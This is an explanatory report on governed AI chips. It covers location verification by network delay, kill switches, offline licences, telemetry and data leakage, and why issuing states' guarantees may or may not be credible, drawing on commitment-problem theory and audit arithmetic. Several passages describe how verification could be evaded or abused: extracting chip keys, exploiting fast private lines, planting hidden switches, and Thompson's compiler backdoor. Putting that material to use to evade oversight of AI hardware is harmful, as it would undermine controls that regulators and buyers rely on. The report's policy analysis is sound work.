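# Credible guarantees against remote disabling and data collection on governed AI chips

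## Governed AI chips and what their buyers fear

A governed AI chip is an AI processor with a feature that lets someone other than the chip's owner check or restrict where or how it runs. The mildest such feature reports the chip's approximate location, while the harshest would stop the chip unless a regulator kept renewing its permission to run. The chips are expensive data-centre accelerators, of which Nvidia's H100 is the best known. The issuing state is the state with legal power over the chips' designers, at present usually the United States.

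Other governments have reason to worry that a feature that lets the US government find a smuggled chip in Shenzhen might also let it switch off a lawfully bought one in Brasília, or watch what people there are doing with it. Here, "buyer government" means the government of the country where the chips run, even if a private company paid for them. Vendors and researchers have offered various guarantees against remote disabling and spying, but it is unclear whether any of these can convince a buyer government that distrusts the state behind the offer.

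### Why the issuing state wants a governed chip

The immediate reason is smuggling. The United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later, but export controls apply at the point of sale and don't themselves reveal where a server goes after it reaches a third country. *Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research institute Epoch AI, gives a median estimate that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's AI computing power. The 90% range is wide, from 290,000 to 1.6 million, largely because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. Customs records also suggest smuggling. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports.

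A chip that reported its own location would close part of that gap. The Chip Security Act, as first introduced in the US Congress, would require location checks. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reported that Nvidia will require specialist AI cloud providers outside the United States to run its monitoring software. The software verifies the identity and location of chips for audits by the US Commerce Department, according to *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (IANS, 2026).

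The longer-term reason is something like arms control. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) starts from the observation that a state may not limit its own AI development if it cannot check that its rivals are doing the same. Chips are convenient to check because they are physical objects, whereas data and algorithms can be copied freely. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) adds that only a few companies control the supply of chips.

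Buyers could also gain from this. O'Gara and colleagues argue that if the US government could see where chips ended up, it would have less reason to extend export controls to whole countries on suspicion of re-export. Some governments that refuse governed chips may get fewer chips or none at all.

### The security parts already on the chip

Most of the proposals repurpose existing parts. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes those in the H100. The manufacturer fuses secret keys into the chip, and these are the basis of a small protected area called the root of trust. When the chip powers up, the root of trust checks the firmware, the low-level software that controls how the rest of the chip behaves. The check relies on a digital signature, a number that only the holder of a private key can compute for a given file and that anyone with the matching public key can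 verify. Changing the file invalidates the signature. Allowing only signed firmware to run is called secure boot.

Baker and colleagues note that in typical implementations, the vendor approves the firmware. The buyer therefore owns the chip but does not decide which firmware it will accept, and many of the fears in this field arise from that lack of control.

In attestation, the chip records which firmware it has loaded, signs the record with its own private key and sends it to a verifier. The verifier uses the matching public key to check that the record came from that chip and that nobody altered it on the way. Location verification also uses the chip's signature, but times the reply. A server at a known location sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs and returns. Because no signal travels faster than light, a chip whose reply arrives within 10 milliseconds of the server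 sending the number must be less than about 1,500 kilometres away.

Telemetry is operating data, such as temperature, power draw and utilisation, that a device sends elsewhere, usually so that the operator can spot a failing unit. The H100 has counters for its arithmetic operations, memory accesses and traffic with other chips.

These parts exist for ordinary commercial reasons, mainly to protect cloud customers' data. But O'Gara and colleagues observe that some governance features may need only these parts plus new firmware or drivers. A buyer therefore cannot avoid the problem by choosing a model without a governance feature, because that model may have much the same parts and the same firmware vendor.

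### Four ways to disable a chip from afar

A kill switch is any means by which an outside party can stop or slow a chip without the owner's consent. One kind is a direct command, in which the firmware halts the chip when it receives a particular message. This is fast and selective, but the message has to reach the chip, so an owner can block it by keeping the data centre off the internet.

However, a hidden switch could work without receiving a message. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) warns that a state might build sabotage into the governance hardware and trigger it with a timer. The sabotage might also cause unpredictable errors, similar to Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges. Such errors could be worse for the buyer than a disabled chip, because they might spoil months of work before anyone suspected the hardware.

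Under an offline licence, a chip runs at full speed only while it holds a current signed permission, so the issuer can restrict the chip by not renewing its licence. In the scheme that O'Gara and colleagues describe, each licence authorises a set amount of computation, which a meter on the chip tracks. Once that amount is used up, the chip slows or stops until the owner obtains another licence. Each licence carries a serial number, so that the owner cannot use it twice, and the identity of one chip, so that the owner cannot copy it to others. Ansari cites a version from the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, in which an unlicensed chip falls to 1% of its normal performance. The design in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) spreads thousands of independent security blocks across each chip, so that an attacker cannot defeat the switch at a single point.

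The issuing state can disable a licensed chip by not renewing its licence. A firewall can't prevent this because there is no message to block, and isolating the data centre doesn't help because someone still has to bring in new licences. Each licence names its chip, so the issuer could disable one ministry's machines without affecting those of a bank next door.

In a malicious update, the vendor, perhaps under government orders, signs new firmware that contains an off-switch or a deliberate slowdown, and the chip accepts it because the signature is genuine. A chip delivered without a kill switch may therefore have one after the next patch. This is technically plausible. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) lists, as a policy option, using firmware updates to add operating licences to AI chips already in service, with the caveat that such licences would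 very probably not hold up against a state that attacked them. That caveat offers some reassurance only to a buyer that knows about the change.

The obvious defence is to stop installing updates. But then the buyer does to itself what the issuing state could do by withholding them.

Withholding works slowly. The issuing state orders the vendor to stop supplying security fixes, spare parts and drivers (the software through which a computer operates the chip). Over the following months, newly discovered holes in the firmware stay open, new AI programs may require drivers that the owner cannot get, and nobody replaces the units that fail. O'Gara and colleagues note that failures are common enough in large clusters to matter, and they assume that an AI chip lasts around three years. The owner therefore has little slack, and would need to replace the whole cluster before long anyway.

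Withholding requires no feature on the chip. Even if a vendor truthfully promised that its chips had no kill switch, and an auditor fully confirmed it, the issuing state could still gradually degrade a country's data centres by withholding. Buyers who treat a "no kill switch" promise as a promise of continued service are therefore mistaken.

A well-intentioned design can also make withholding take effect much faster. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes the FlexHEG, a tamper-proof enclosure that holds the AI chip and a separate "guarantee processor", which checks or enforces agreed rules. To keep every device current, the guarantee processor could block the chip unless the owner installs a firmware update at regular intervals, for example every three months. Whoever signs the updates could then shut the chip down within three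 months by withholding one.

### Four levels of data collection

A government may never notice that its computers are leaking data, though it usually notices when they stop working. It therefore has to consider what data a chip could leak, as well as what the vendor admits to collecting.

The lowest level of data collection covers a chip's identity and rough location. This gives away little about a commercial cloud company, but a list of a defence ministry's chips by site shows where its computing is. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, an American group that opposes mandatory location features, adds that hostile hackers could obtain the same list by exploiting a flaw in the feature.

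Operating telemetry can reveal a good deal about what a machine is used for. Ansari reports that classifiers have distinguished AI training from other work with 95% accuracy across ten model architectures, using measurements such as power consumption, network bandwidth and memory use. That figure comes from cooperative settings, and no one has systematically tested the method against owners who disguise their work. But most owners do not disguise their work, so a party that promises to collect "only telemetry" could still learn a fair amount about how they use their chips.

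A workload description is a statement, ideally signed by the chip, about what the chip has been computing. O'Gara and colleagues distinguish these descriptions by depth. A shallow one gives the quantity of computation, and a deeper one classifies the work, for example as training a model or running a finished one. The deepest covers particulars, such as whether the training data contained material relevant to weapons. An agreement to limit AI development would probably need some of this information, but an official looking for smuggled chips mostly would not.

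The highest level is content, meaning the data, the code and the model's weights (the numbers a model learns in training). Designers generally try to keep content private. Yet the FlexHEG guarantee processor would sit between the AI chip and the rest of the world, with access to everything that passes between them, because it would need that access to verify what the chip had done. The content stays private only if the processor sends out nothing but the agreed conclusions. Baker and colleagues concede that, without strong precautions, the designer of a monitoring device that attaches to AI chips could give it hidden functions for espionage or sabotage.

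### Three kinds of buyer

An ally of the issuing state, such as Japan or Germany, worries about depending on that state for computing, because a future president could use access as leverage in a trade dispute. It probably does not expect sabotage. Evidence that abuse would be visible and would harm the abuser may be enough to reassure it. If not, it can turn to other suppliers. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy warns that mandatory location features could push countries to do so, including to Chinese suppliers.

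A non-aligned state wants to keep buying from everyone and is already under suspicion. The US rules of November 2026 that Martin describes require a licence to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, on the ground that these countries present a higher than normal risk of diversion. (Thailand is a US treaty ally, so the two kinds of buyer overlap.) A non-aligned government has little say over how Nvidia designs a chip and may have no laboratory able to take one apart, so it has to choose someone else to inspect the chips.

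A rival state assumes hostile intent. China is the obvious example, and its regulators have publicly raised the possibility that Nvidia's products contain backdoors, which are hidden ways into a device that bypass its stated access controls. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, doubt that a fully published design would satisfy a sufficiently suspicious state, because a designer can plant a weakness too subtle for reviewers to find. Such a state may insist on hardware that it helped to design from scratch.

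### Five guarantees and their common difficulty

The guarantees on offer fall into five kinds:

- Minimal disclosure means that the chip reveals only what a check requires, for instance that it is inside a permitted region, without its exact position.
- A no-kill-switch guarantee is an undertaking that the chip contains no means for an outsider to stop it or slow it down.
- Divided control of the keys means that several parties must cooperate to sign firmware or a licence, so that no single government can do so alone.
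- Independent audit means that experts outside the vendor and the issuing state examine the design, the firmware and samples of the finished chips.
- Legal commitments are statutes, contracts or treaties that forbid the issuing state or the vendor to disable chips or collect data from them.

Limiting what the issuing state can do with the feature also limits what the feature can enforce. Ansari calls the main objection to remote disablement political, since many states will not accept one government holding that power. Ansari also points out that the International Atomic Energy Agency, the usual model for AI inspection, cannot switch off reactors. Petrie and colleagues make a similar case for FlexHEG devices that only verify, which they say would give states no new coercive power. This seems right, but a smuggled chip that can only report that it is in Shenzhen will keep working there, and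 being detected does little to deter a smuggler.

Baker and colleagues sketch an intermediate design, a licensing scheme in which the chip owner's side approves its own licences while the foreign verifier watches each request but cannot veto it. This would help expose a secret data centre but would not help shut it down. An issuing state that accepts these terms still has to respond to any violation it discovers, and it could refuse further chips, updates and parts, among other means. Giving up the ability to disable chips remotely therefore shifts some of the coercion to the supply relationship, which a guarantee about the chip does not cover.

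## Theory: when a promise not to use a power can be believed

A guarantee about a governed chip is a promise about how the issuing state will behave later, probably during a dispute. Such promises face what economists and political scientists call a commitment problem. Both sides would gain from a deal, but one of them will later have a reason to break it, and the other expects this and refuses to sign. Sincerity doesn't help much, because the officials who made the promise may have left office by the time it matters.

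### The commitment problem

Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, argued that a bargainer can gain by giving up options. Corporations, for example, benefit from their legal "right to be sued", because few people would lend to a company that they couldn't take to court. Schelling also describes a kidnapper who would like to release his prisoner. The prisoner is willing to promise not to inform on him, but has no way to make that promise binding once free. An issuing state that offers assurances about its chips is in roughly the prisoner's position.

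Better information about the other side's motives does not necessarily solve this. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) imagines two gunslingers. Each would rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. They understand each other perfectly, but without a sheriff to enforce a truce, neither can trust the other to keep it. Expecting to meet many more times doesn't help either, because a gunslinger who is betrayed dies and can't retaliate.

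Fearon's other main case is a shift in power. A state growing stronger cannot bind itself not to exploit its strength later, so a declining rival may attack now, even though both would prefer a lasting settlement to war. Powell (2006) traces Fearon's various commitment problems to one mechanism, a large and rapid shift in power. Governed chips could produce a milder version. A country that moves its banks and ministries onto them depends on them more each year, which increases the issuing state's leverage. The buying country may therefore turn down a purchase that would have benefited both governments.

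Verbal assurances do little to fix this. Fearon shows that if a speaker loses nothing by making a statement, and would make it even if it were false, the listener should learn nothing from it. An issuing state would deny having a kill switch whether or not it had one.

Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021), in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, point out that a threat works only if the target believes it will be left alone when it complies. Power makes the threat more believable but the assurance less so. They tested this by surveying a representative sample of US citizens about an imaginary dispute with China. When the scenario gave China more power, respondents found its threats more credible and its assurances less credible, while a history of Chinese restraint made the assurances more credible. Because the respondents were ordinary citizens, the result is only suggestive about governments.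 But Pauly (2025), in *The Art of Coercion*, finds a similar dilemma in attempts to stop nuclear programmes in South Africa, Iraq, Libya and Iran. The same trade-off applies to governed chips. The better a feature is at disabling a smuggler's chips, the more a lawful buyer has to fear from it.

Suppose the issuing state has promised not to disable a buyer's chips but would gain G by secretly doing so. With probability d, the buyer finds out and can prove who did it, and the issuing state then loses C. The promise is credible if d × C is greater than G, or if the state has no means of breaking it. G might be small in a tariff dispute and enormous in a war, so the same promise can be credible in one and worthless in the other.

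### Removing, sharing, exposing and punishing

Guarantees can affect this condition in four ways. They can remove the power, require someone else's consent to use it, raise d by making its use visible, or raise C by punishing its use.

Taking the power away is the most robust option, because it works however large G becomes. Schelling suggests that two countries that want to keep an island out of military use may have to make the island useless. A time lock on a bank vault protects the manager from threats, because the manager can't open it early. Leaving the off-switch out of a chip and never collecting the data are guarantees of this kind. Petrie and colleagues apply the idea to the FlexHEG's tamper response, which wipes the device's secrets if someone opens the enclosure. They would keep that circuit separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody could trigger it remotely. But the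 buyer has to check that the power is gone.

A well-known example of sharing the power is England after the Glorious Revolution of 1688. In *Constitutions and Commitment*, North and Weingast (1989) studied why lenders came to trust the English government after that point. Earlier kings had been unreliable borrowers. In 1617 James I borrowed about £100,000 in London for one year at 10%, paid the interest, and then refused to return the principal, which the lenders waited for until 1628. After 1688 the Crown needed Parliament's consent to change the terms of a loan, Parliament could audit its spending, and the king could no longer dismiss judges at will. Parliament had also recently removed a king, which made the arrangement easier to enforce.

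Government debt then rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697. Interest on long-term loans fell from 14% in the early 1690s to 3% in the 1730s. North and Weingast read the increased borrowing and lower rates as evidence that lenders saw less risk. The evidence comes from one country during a period when much else was changing, so it can't isolate the effect of the institutions. It also suggests that trust takes time to develop even under good institutions, since lenders were still charging 14% several years after the Revolution.

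A more important difference for chips is that Parliament represented wealth holders, the sort of people who lent the money, whereas a ministry in Brasília is not represented in the US Congress. American checks and balances therefore protect the ministry only when some American institution happens to take its side. To copy the English arrangement, the buyer or someone it trusts would have to hold a share of the power. Petrie and colleagues propose something like this, with changes to a chip's rules requiring signatures from several key states or a large majority of participants. Threshold signatures are the cryptographic tool for this.

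Schelling illustrates visibility with an image from the journalist Walter Lippmann of a jewellery shop's plate-glass window, which anyone can break but not without an uproar. An expired licence is similarly visible, because the owner knows at once that the chip has slowed down and can see who failed to renew it. Sabotage through random-looking errors is much harder to notice. Spying is also hard to notice, so visibility protects better against disabling than against data collection.

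Punishment includes lawsuits, forfeited deposits and trade retaliation. Schelling warns that a contractual penalty is weaker than it looks if whoever is owed the money can be persuaded to waive it. A state that makes a promise may also control the court that hears the lawsuit or the bank that holds the deposit. For example, a deposit held in New York would do little to bind the US government.

Sabotage is deterred only if it is both visible and punishable, because the expected penalty is the chance that the buyer can prove it, d, multiplied by the penalty, C. If a buyer could prove only one sabotage in ten, the penalty would have to be more than ten times the gain. Being able to prove every sabotage would not protect a buyer that had no way to retaliate.

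The five guarantees fit this scheme fairly well. Minimal disclosure and the absence of a kill switch remove power, divided keys share it, and legal commitments mostly punish its use. Audit is the exception because it doesn't restrain anyone. It is meant to show that the power is gone or that nobody has used it.

### Why absence is harder to show than presence

Schelling observes that a true claim is usually easier to prove than a false one. A healthy person can ask a reputable doctor to confirm their health, and an honest firm can show its audited books. But an honest chipmaker has no similarly easy way to prove that its product contains no kill switch.

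An investigator can prove that a switch exists by finding it, but proving that none exists requires ruling out every place it could be and every signal that might trigger it. Testing from the outside won't do this, because a switch could respond only to one secret 128-bit number, and a tester trying a billion numbers per second would need about 10²² years to try them all.

Reading the design can also fail to reveal a hidden function, as Thompson (1984) shows in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, described an attack on a compiler, the program that translates human-readable source code into the binary code that a machine runs. He altered the compiler so that whenever it translated Unix's login program, it added a secret password that would let him into any account. Anyone who read the compiler's source code would have spotted this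 change quickly.

So he added another alteration. Each new version of the compiler was translated by an earlier copy, and the added code detected when this was happening and inserted both alterations into the result. Thompson could then translate the altered source once, install the binary, and delete both alterations from the source. Anyone who later used the installed compiler to build a new one from clean source would get a compromised compiler.

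Thompson concluded that no amount of reading source code protects a user from untrusted code, and that deliberately planted bugs become harder to detect at lower levels of the machine. He thought a well-installed bug in microcode, the instructions built into a processor, would be almost impossible to find. A buyer government that reads a chip's published firmware is likewise still trusting the compiler, the circuit layout software and the factory.

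An annotator of Thompson's lecture points to a countermeasure that partly solves this problem for software. An investigator uses a second compiler, from an unrelated source, to build the suspect compiler from its published code, then uses the result to build that code again. If the suspect compiler contains nothing hidden and compilation is deterministic, the final binary should exactly match what the suspect compiler produces when it builds the published code itself. The second compiler must not contain the same hidden code, and the method doesn't check the chip, which somebody has to inspect physically.

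Thompson's argument is about whether a hidden switch is possible, and a buyer can't use it to estimate how likely a given chip is to contain one. A government that refused every device that could contain one would have to do without computers.

### What a clean audit is worth

A buyer can use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, to work out how much reassurance to take from an imperfect audit. Suppose an audit finds a switch 70% of the time when one is present and never raises a false alarm. The 70% is only an illustration, and laboratories would have to measure real detection rates. A chip with a switch then passes 30% of the time, and a chip without one always passes.

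If a government initially believes there is a 20% chance that a chip has a switch, it would expect 20 out of 100 such chips to have one. Of those 20, 6 would pass the audit, along with all 80 clean chips, so the chance that a chip that passed has a switch is 6 in 86, or about 7%. If the government starts at 60%, 18 chips with switches and 40 without would pass, so the chance is 18 in 58, or about 31%.

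The table adds two variations. In the first, three auditors each have an independent 70% chance of finding the switch. In the second, the buyer thinks there is a 50% chance that a single auditor would cover up a switch, so a chip with a switch would pass 65% of the time.

| Suspicion before the audit | After one clean audit | After three independent clean audits | After one clean audit, if the auditor might cover up |
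|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 7% | 0.7% | 14% |
| 60% | 31% | 4% | 49% |

If the 20% estimate is an ally's and the 60% estimate is a rival's, the rival is still more suspicious after a clean audit than the ally was before it. Both governments are being reasonable, since they received the same evidence but started with different estimates. A single clean audit would lower the rival's estimate to 7% only if the detection rate were 95%.

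Whether a 7% or 31% chance that a switch exists is low enough depends on the stakes. Assume for simplicity that the issuing state would certainly use any switch that existed. The ally, at 7%, should then accept the chips if the harm from being cut off would be less than about 14 times the value of the chips to it. For the rival, at 31%, the limit is about three times. A rival is also more likely to be cut off when the loss would do great harm, such as at the start of a war.

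Repeating the audit may add very little assurance. The figures for three audits are correct only if the auditors' failures are independent, and three laboratories that use the same technique may all miss the same switch.

Distrust of the auditor is a bigger problem. An even chance of a cover-up is probably too low an estimate for a rival, since a state willing to plant a switch would presumably also be willing to pressure the auditor. If the rival is certain that the auditor would hide a switch, a clean report leaves its suspicion at 60%. A rival therefore needs to choose at least one auditor, while an ally may accept a reputable firm from the issuing state. The issuing state may object to this, because an inspector thorough enough to find a hidden switch will also learn a lot about how the chip works.

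All these figures describe the chip on the day of the audit. If the vendor can still install new firmware, the buyer's suspicion should gradually rise again.

### Whether the seller's reputation is bond enough

A sceptic might reply that these mechanisms are unnecessary because the value of future sales already acts as a bond, and a larger one than any court would impose. One proven kill switch could cost Nvidia a large part of its foreign chip business. The US government would also lose, because it wants other countries to depend on American technology.

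A government's concern for its reputation can make its promises believable. North and Weingast accept that the prospect of future loans gives rulers a reason to repay today's, and say that medieval states by and large built reputations for honouring their debts. For an ally worried about interference with its chips during a minor trade dispute, reputation may well be enough.

The threat of losing future trade is a weaker deterrent in a crisis. Suppose the trade is worth v a year to the issuing state, and that the state values each year at a fraction δ of the year before. All future trade is then worth v × δ/(1 − δ). For a calm and patient government with δ at 0.9, that equals nine years of trade. For a government fighting for survival with δ at 0.5, it equals only one. A betrayal that gained the equivalent of three years of trade would tempt only the government in crisis. North and Weingast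 make this argument about early modern wars, when rulers who feared losing everything repeatedly defaulted.

Reputation is also a weaker deterrent to breaking a promise when the injured party is replaceable. North and Weingast recount that Edward I of England confiscated the wealth of the Jews, who had been lending to him, once Italian merchants were operating on a larger scale. Similarly, losing one country's orders costs a chip vendor little if other customers are waiting to buy the same chips.

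Schelling raises another objection, which is that pledging a reputation works only if outsiders can observe whether the promise was kept. Hidden sabotage or spying may never come to light. The reputation at stake is also mostly the vendor's, while the order to break the promise would come from the state. Heavy losses for Nvidia's shareholders might not change a president's mind in wartime. Other customers might not even lose trust. If the United States disabled the chips of a country it was fighting, Japan could reasonably conclude that its own chips were safe.

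Dividing the deal into small steps can strengthen reputation. Schelling recommends this for parties who don't yet trust each other, since neither risks much at any stage and each step makes the relationship more valuable. A buyer could take chips in small batches and keep essential services on other hardware. This works only while the parties could survive any betrayal, so it would not have helped Fearon's gunslingers.

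### What theory cannot settle

The theory gives the condition d × C > G but not the values of d, C or G. The chance of detection (d) depends on what laboratories can find in a modern chip. The cost (C) and the gain (G) depend on the crisis, and governments rarely publish their estimates of either.

Researchers have tried to measure one part of C, the political damage leaders suffer at home when they break their word. In *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*, Fearon (1994) modelled these "audience costs" for leaders who back down in a public confrontation. If they also applied to promises of restraint, a president's public pledge not to disable foreign chips would be somewhat credible.

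Evidence is mixed on whether the public punishes a leader for breaking a promise not to act. Levy, McKoy and colleagues (2015), in *Backing Out or Backing In?*, asked about 2,200 people to judge a US president's response to an invasion abroad. The president lost support for promising to stay out and then sending troops, though less than for threatening to fight and then doing nothing. Citing new information reduced the penalty, and a president who had just disabled another country's chips could easily claim to have new information. *Backing Out but Backing In Audience Costs?* (2022) reports that other researchers repeated the experiment in 2021 and found no loss of support for breaking the promise to stay out.

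Historical evidence may not settle the disagreement either. *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace* (Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco, 2018) describes a conventional view that nobody can measure these costs, because leaders who expected a heavy penalty would avoid it. In any case, the voters in these experiments were judging a decision to send soldiers into a war. It is far from clear that they would care as much about the shutdown of a data centre in another country.

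## Designs that limit what a chip discloses

A promise not to misuse data is easier to believe if the data never reaches the party making the promise. Designers have therefore tried to find how little a governed chip could disclose and still be useful to the issuing state. To catch smugglers, that state needs to know little more than whether a chip is still in a permitted country. Verifying compliance with an agreement to limit AI development would require information about what the chip is computing, which is much harder to provide without exposing the owner's work.

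### How a timed reply limits distance

In delay-based location verification, a server at a known place, called a landmark, times how long the chip takes to sign and return a random number. The chip can't prepare its reply in advance because the number is random, and an accomplice closer to the landmark can't answer for it without the signing key, which only the chip holds.

The time taken then limits the distance. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond, roughly two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, gives the formula

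D = 200 × T

where D is the greatest possible distance in kilometres and T is the one-way travel time in milliseconds. The landmark measures a round trip, so it halves the result. A round trip of 10 milliseconds gives a T of 5 and puts the chip within 1,000 km. Radio and satellite signals travel faster than light in glass, so a cautious verifier would multiply by 300 instead and conclude only that the chip is within 1,500 km.

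A chip's owner can delay its reply to a landmark but can't send it before the query arrives. Shenzhen is about 2,500 km from Kuala Lumpur, so a chip there needs at least 25 milliseconds to answer a Malaysian landmark by fibre. Its owner could delay the reply to 50 milliseconds, making the chip look up to 5,000 km away, but could not cut the time to 10 milliseconds. Routing traffic through a proxy also adds delay. A quick reply is therefore strong evidence that the chip is nearby, but a slow one proves very little because the chip may be far away or on a bad connection.

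Bad connections are common. IAPS describes a packet that travelled 11,050 km between Moscow and New York, which are about 7,500 km apart. IAPS also tested the strict speed-of-light limit on real network timings and found that chips in permitted places would often fail it, perhaps more than half the time.

In an undated implementation outline, also titled *Location Verification for AI Chips*, the landmarks calibrate the system by pinging one another across known distances. The system uses these timings to set a likely maximum distance for each delay, with about 95% of the observations falling below that maximum. Each landmark then pings the chip around 20 times and uses the fastest reply, and the system combines the results from several landmarks into a probable region for the chip.

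Calibration narrows the estimate but weakens the guarantee, which now depends on typical internet routes as well as physics. Suppose ordinary traffic always took routes as indirect as the Moscow packet's. The system would then count each millisecond of one-way delay as about 136 km, so a chip 1,000 km away on a straight private cable would appear to be only 680 km away. An unusually fast line can therefore make a chip appear closer than it is, even though added delay can't. IAPS accepts that well-equipped adversaries could exploit this.

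Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that a smuggler with physical access to a chip may also be able to extract its key. A computer near the landmark could then use the key to answer for a chip running in Shenzhen. They propose recognising each chip by its hardware characteristics instead, and their prototype re-identified chips with up to 100% accuracy in small-scale tests.

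### How accurate the estimates are

An error of one millisecond in the round trip moves the limit by 100 km, and any time the chip spends signing counts as travel time. Accuracy therefore depends heavily on the network and the number of nearby landmarks. IAPS puts the accuracy of delay methods at about 10 to 1,000 km. The implementation outline cites accuracy within 100 km in Europe, using 80 landmarks, and similar accuracy in the United States, using 450. The American result comes from *BFT-PoLoc* (2024), by Sheng, Sevani and colleagues, who built a working service that locates internet addresses.

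Groups that support mandatory location checks give similar numbers. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* puts the median accuracy at about 60 miles, and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund says about 50. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University puts the best achievable accuracy at about 20 miles, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), which took the figure from Tech Times. These estimates don't necessarily conflict, because a system with a median error of 60 miles could still be accurate to 20 miles in the best conditions.

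Whether this is accurate enough depends on the border. Singapore and Kuala Lumpur are about 300 km apart, which leaves some margin. Gdansk in Poland is only about 100 km from the Russian exclave of Kaliningrad, so a system with a median error of 100 km could easily confuse them. The imprecision gives buyers some protection, because even a system with an error of 20 miles can't show which of several nearby data centres holds a chip.

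The basic method works on existing hardware. The Foundation for American Innovation reports that a small team demonstrated it on Nvidia's H100, and Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* says the method already has commercial uses. Nvidia's own monitoring software also infers location from network delay, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips*. However, most of the published accuracy figures come from ordinary internet servers, so they are only a guide to how well the method would locate AI chips whose owners were trying to fake their location.

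CSET compared this method with the alternatives. Only pings and physical inspections were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable, according to CSET researcher Jacob Feldgoise in *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026). GPS failed on security, and IAPS cites an attack on it that cost about $200. CSET also simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than pings. IAPS estimates that a simple software system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years.

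### What a ping gives away

Even this small exchange discloses several facts. The signature identifies the chip, and a sales registry could link that identity to a buyer. The timing of the reply gives the chip's rough location. The reply also shows that the chip is switched on and connected, and the network address it comes from may identify the operator or its internet provider.

These facts reveal more when collected from thousands of chips over several months. They could show when a ministry's new cluster started up and how often it failed. IAPS suggests that regulators could use location checks to find large groups of active chips and roughly estimate the size of the model they were training. A system that collects no data about workloads could therefore still reveal something about them.

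A ping does not reveal the owner's data or code. It also doesn't show who is using the chip, which Voltgrid News considers a weakness because a customer in China could remotely rent a chip in Malaysia.

The owner also has to let the messages through its firewall. In the implementation outline, most AI chips can't run the protocol themselves, so an ordinary processor in the same server relays the messages. A suspicious buyer could make that processor record and restrict what passes through it. However, the outline also specifies an encrypted connection between chip and landmark, which keeps out eavesdroppers but may also prevent the owner from reading what its own chip sends. A suspicious buyer should therefore ask for messages that the chip signs but does not encrypt, and add its own encryption afterwards.

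### How to reveal less

The buyer could run the landmarks itself, but the issuing state would not rely on those landmarks alone because the buyer could report false times. The method in *BFT-PoLoc* tolerates some dishonest landmarks, so the buyer, the issuing state and a neutral body could each run a share. Another option in the implementation outline is to run the landmark's software in a protected area that attests to its code. The buyer could then own the server while the issuing state checked which program it was running. The issuing state would also need to know that nobody had moved the server, which other landmarks could test by pinging it.

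Landmarks could also withhold the exact response times and report only whether each chip was inside the permitted area. The buyer would have to trust the landmarks' operator to do this, unless the buyer hid the exact times itself by adding delay. Suppose the buyer has agreed to show that its chips are within 1,000 km of a landmark, which means answering within 10 milliseconds. A chip 300 km away could answer in about 3 milliseconds. If the buyer's equipment holds the reply back for another 6, the response time shows only that the chip is within about 900 km. This works only if the issuing state accepts a simple upper limit. A system that combines delays from many landmarks might treat the padded replies as attempted evasion.

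Hiding the chip's identity is harder. The issuing state has to know that one chip in Malaysia isn't replying on behalf of 50 others in Shenzhen, so each chip needs to be distinguishable. The landmarks could still report only that all 5,000 chips sold to a buyer had replied, without disclosing each chip's history.

Less frequent checks would also limit what a chip discloses. Hourly pings produce 8,760 readings a year for each chip, while quarterly checks would produce four sets of readings. Each set would probably need several readings, because the outline recommends repeating measurements over hours or days before accusing anyone. With quarterly checks, a smuggler could use a diverted chip for up to three months before detection, or a twelfth of a three-year working life, which seems a small loss for the issuing state. IAPS notes that either the chip or the landmark can start the exchange.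 If the chip starts it, the buyer can choose when and doesn't have to accept unexpected messages from outside.

A data centre with no outside connection can't answer pings, so someone has to visit. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes a version of the bill that would accept periodic on-site audits instead of technical checks. Nvidia also plans on-site checks of overseas cloud providers, according to *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* (Udinmwen, 2026).

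Inspectors may see the building, the staff and other equipment, so a single visit can disclose more than years of pings. But the buyer can escort them and knows roughly what they saw. Rehman argues that visits must be random or at very short notice, since an owner with enough warning could move incriminating equipment. A defence ministry may find this hard to accept, although inspectors from a neutral country might make it easier.

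### Checking use without exporting the data

Verifying an agreement about AI development is harder, because the evidence is the owner's confidential work. FlexHEG addresses this with a guarantee processor that examines the work inside the machine and releases only a conclusion.

In *Part II* of the FlexHEG report series, Petrie and Aarne (2025) propose an "Interlock" design that places this processor directly in the path of data entering and leaving the AI chip. The processor can therefore check the chip's work without relying on the chip's own reports. They suggest building it into the network interface controller, the component that connects the chip to other machines. Companies other than the chip's designer might be able to make this component, so a buyer could have some say in who makes it.

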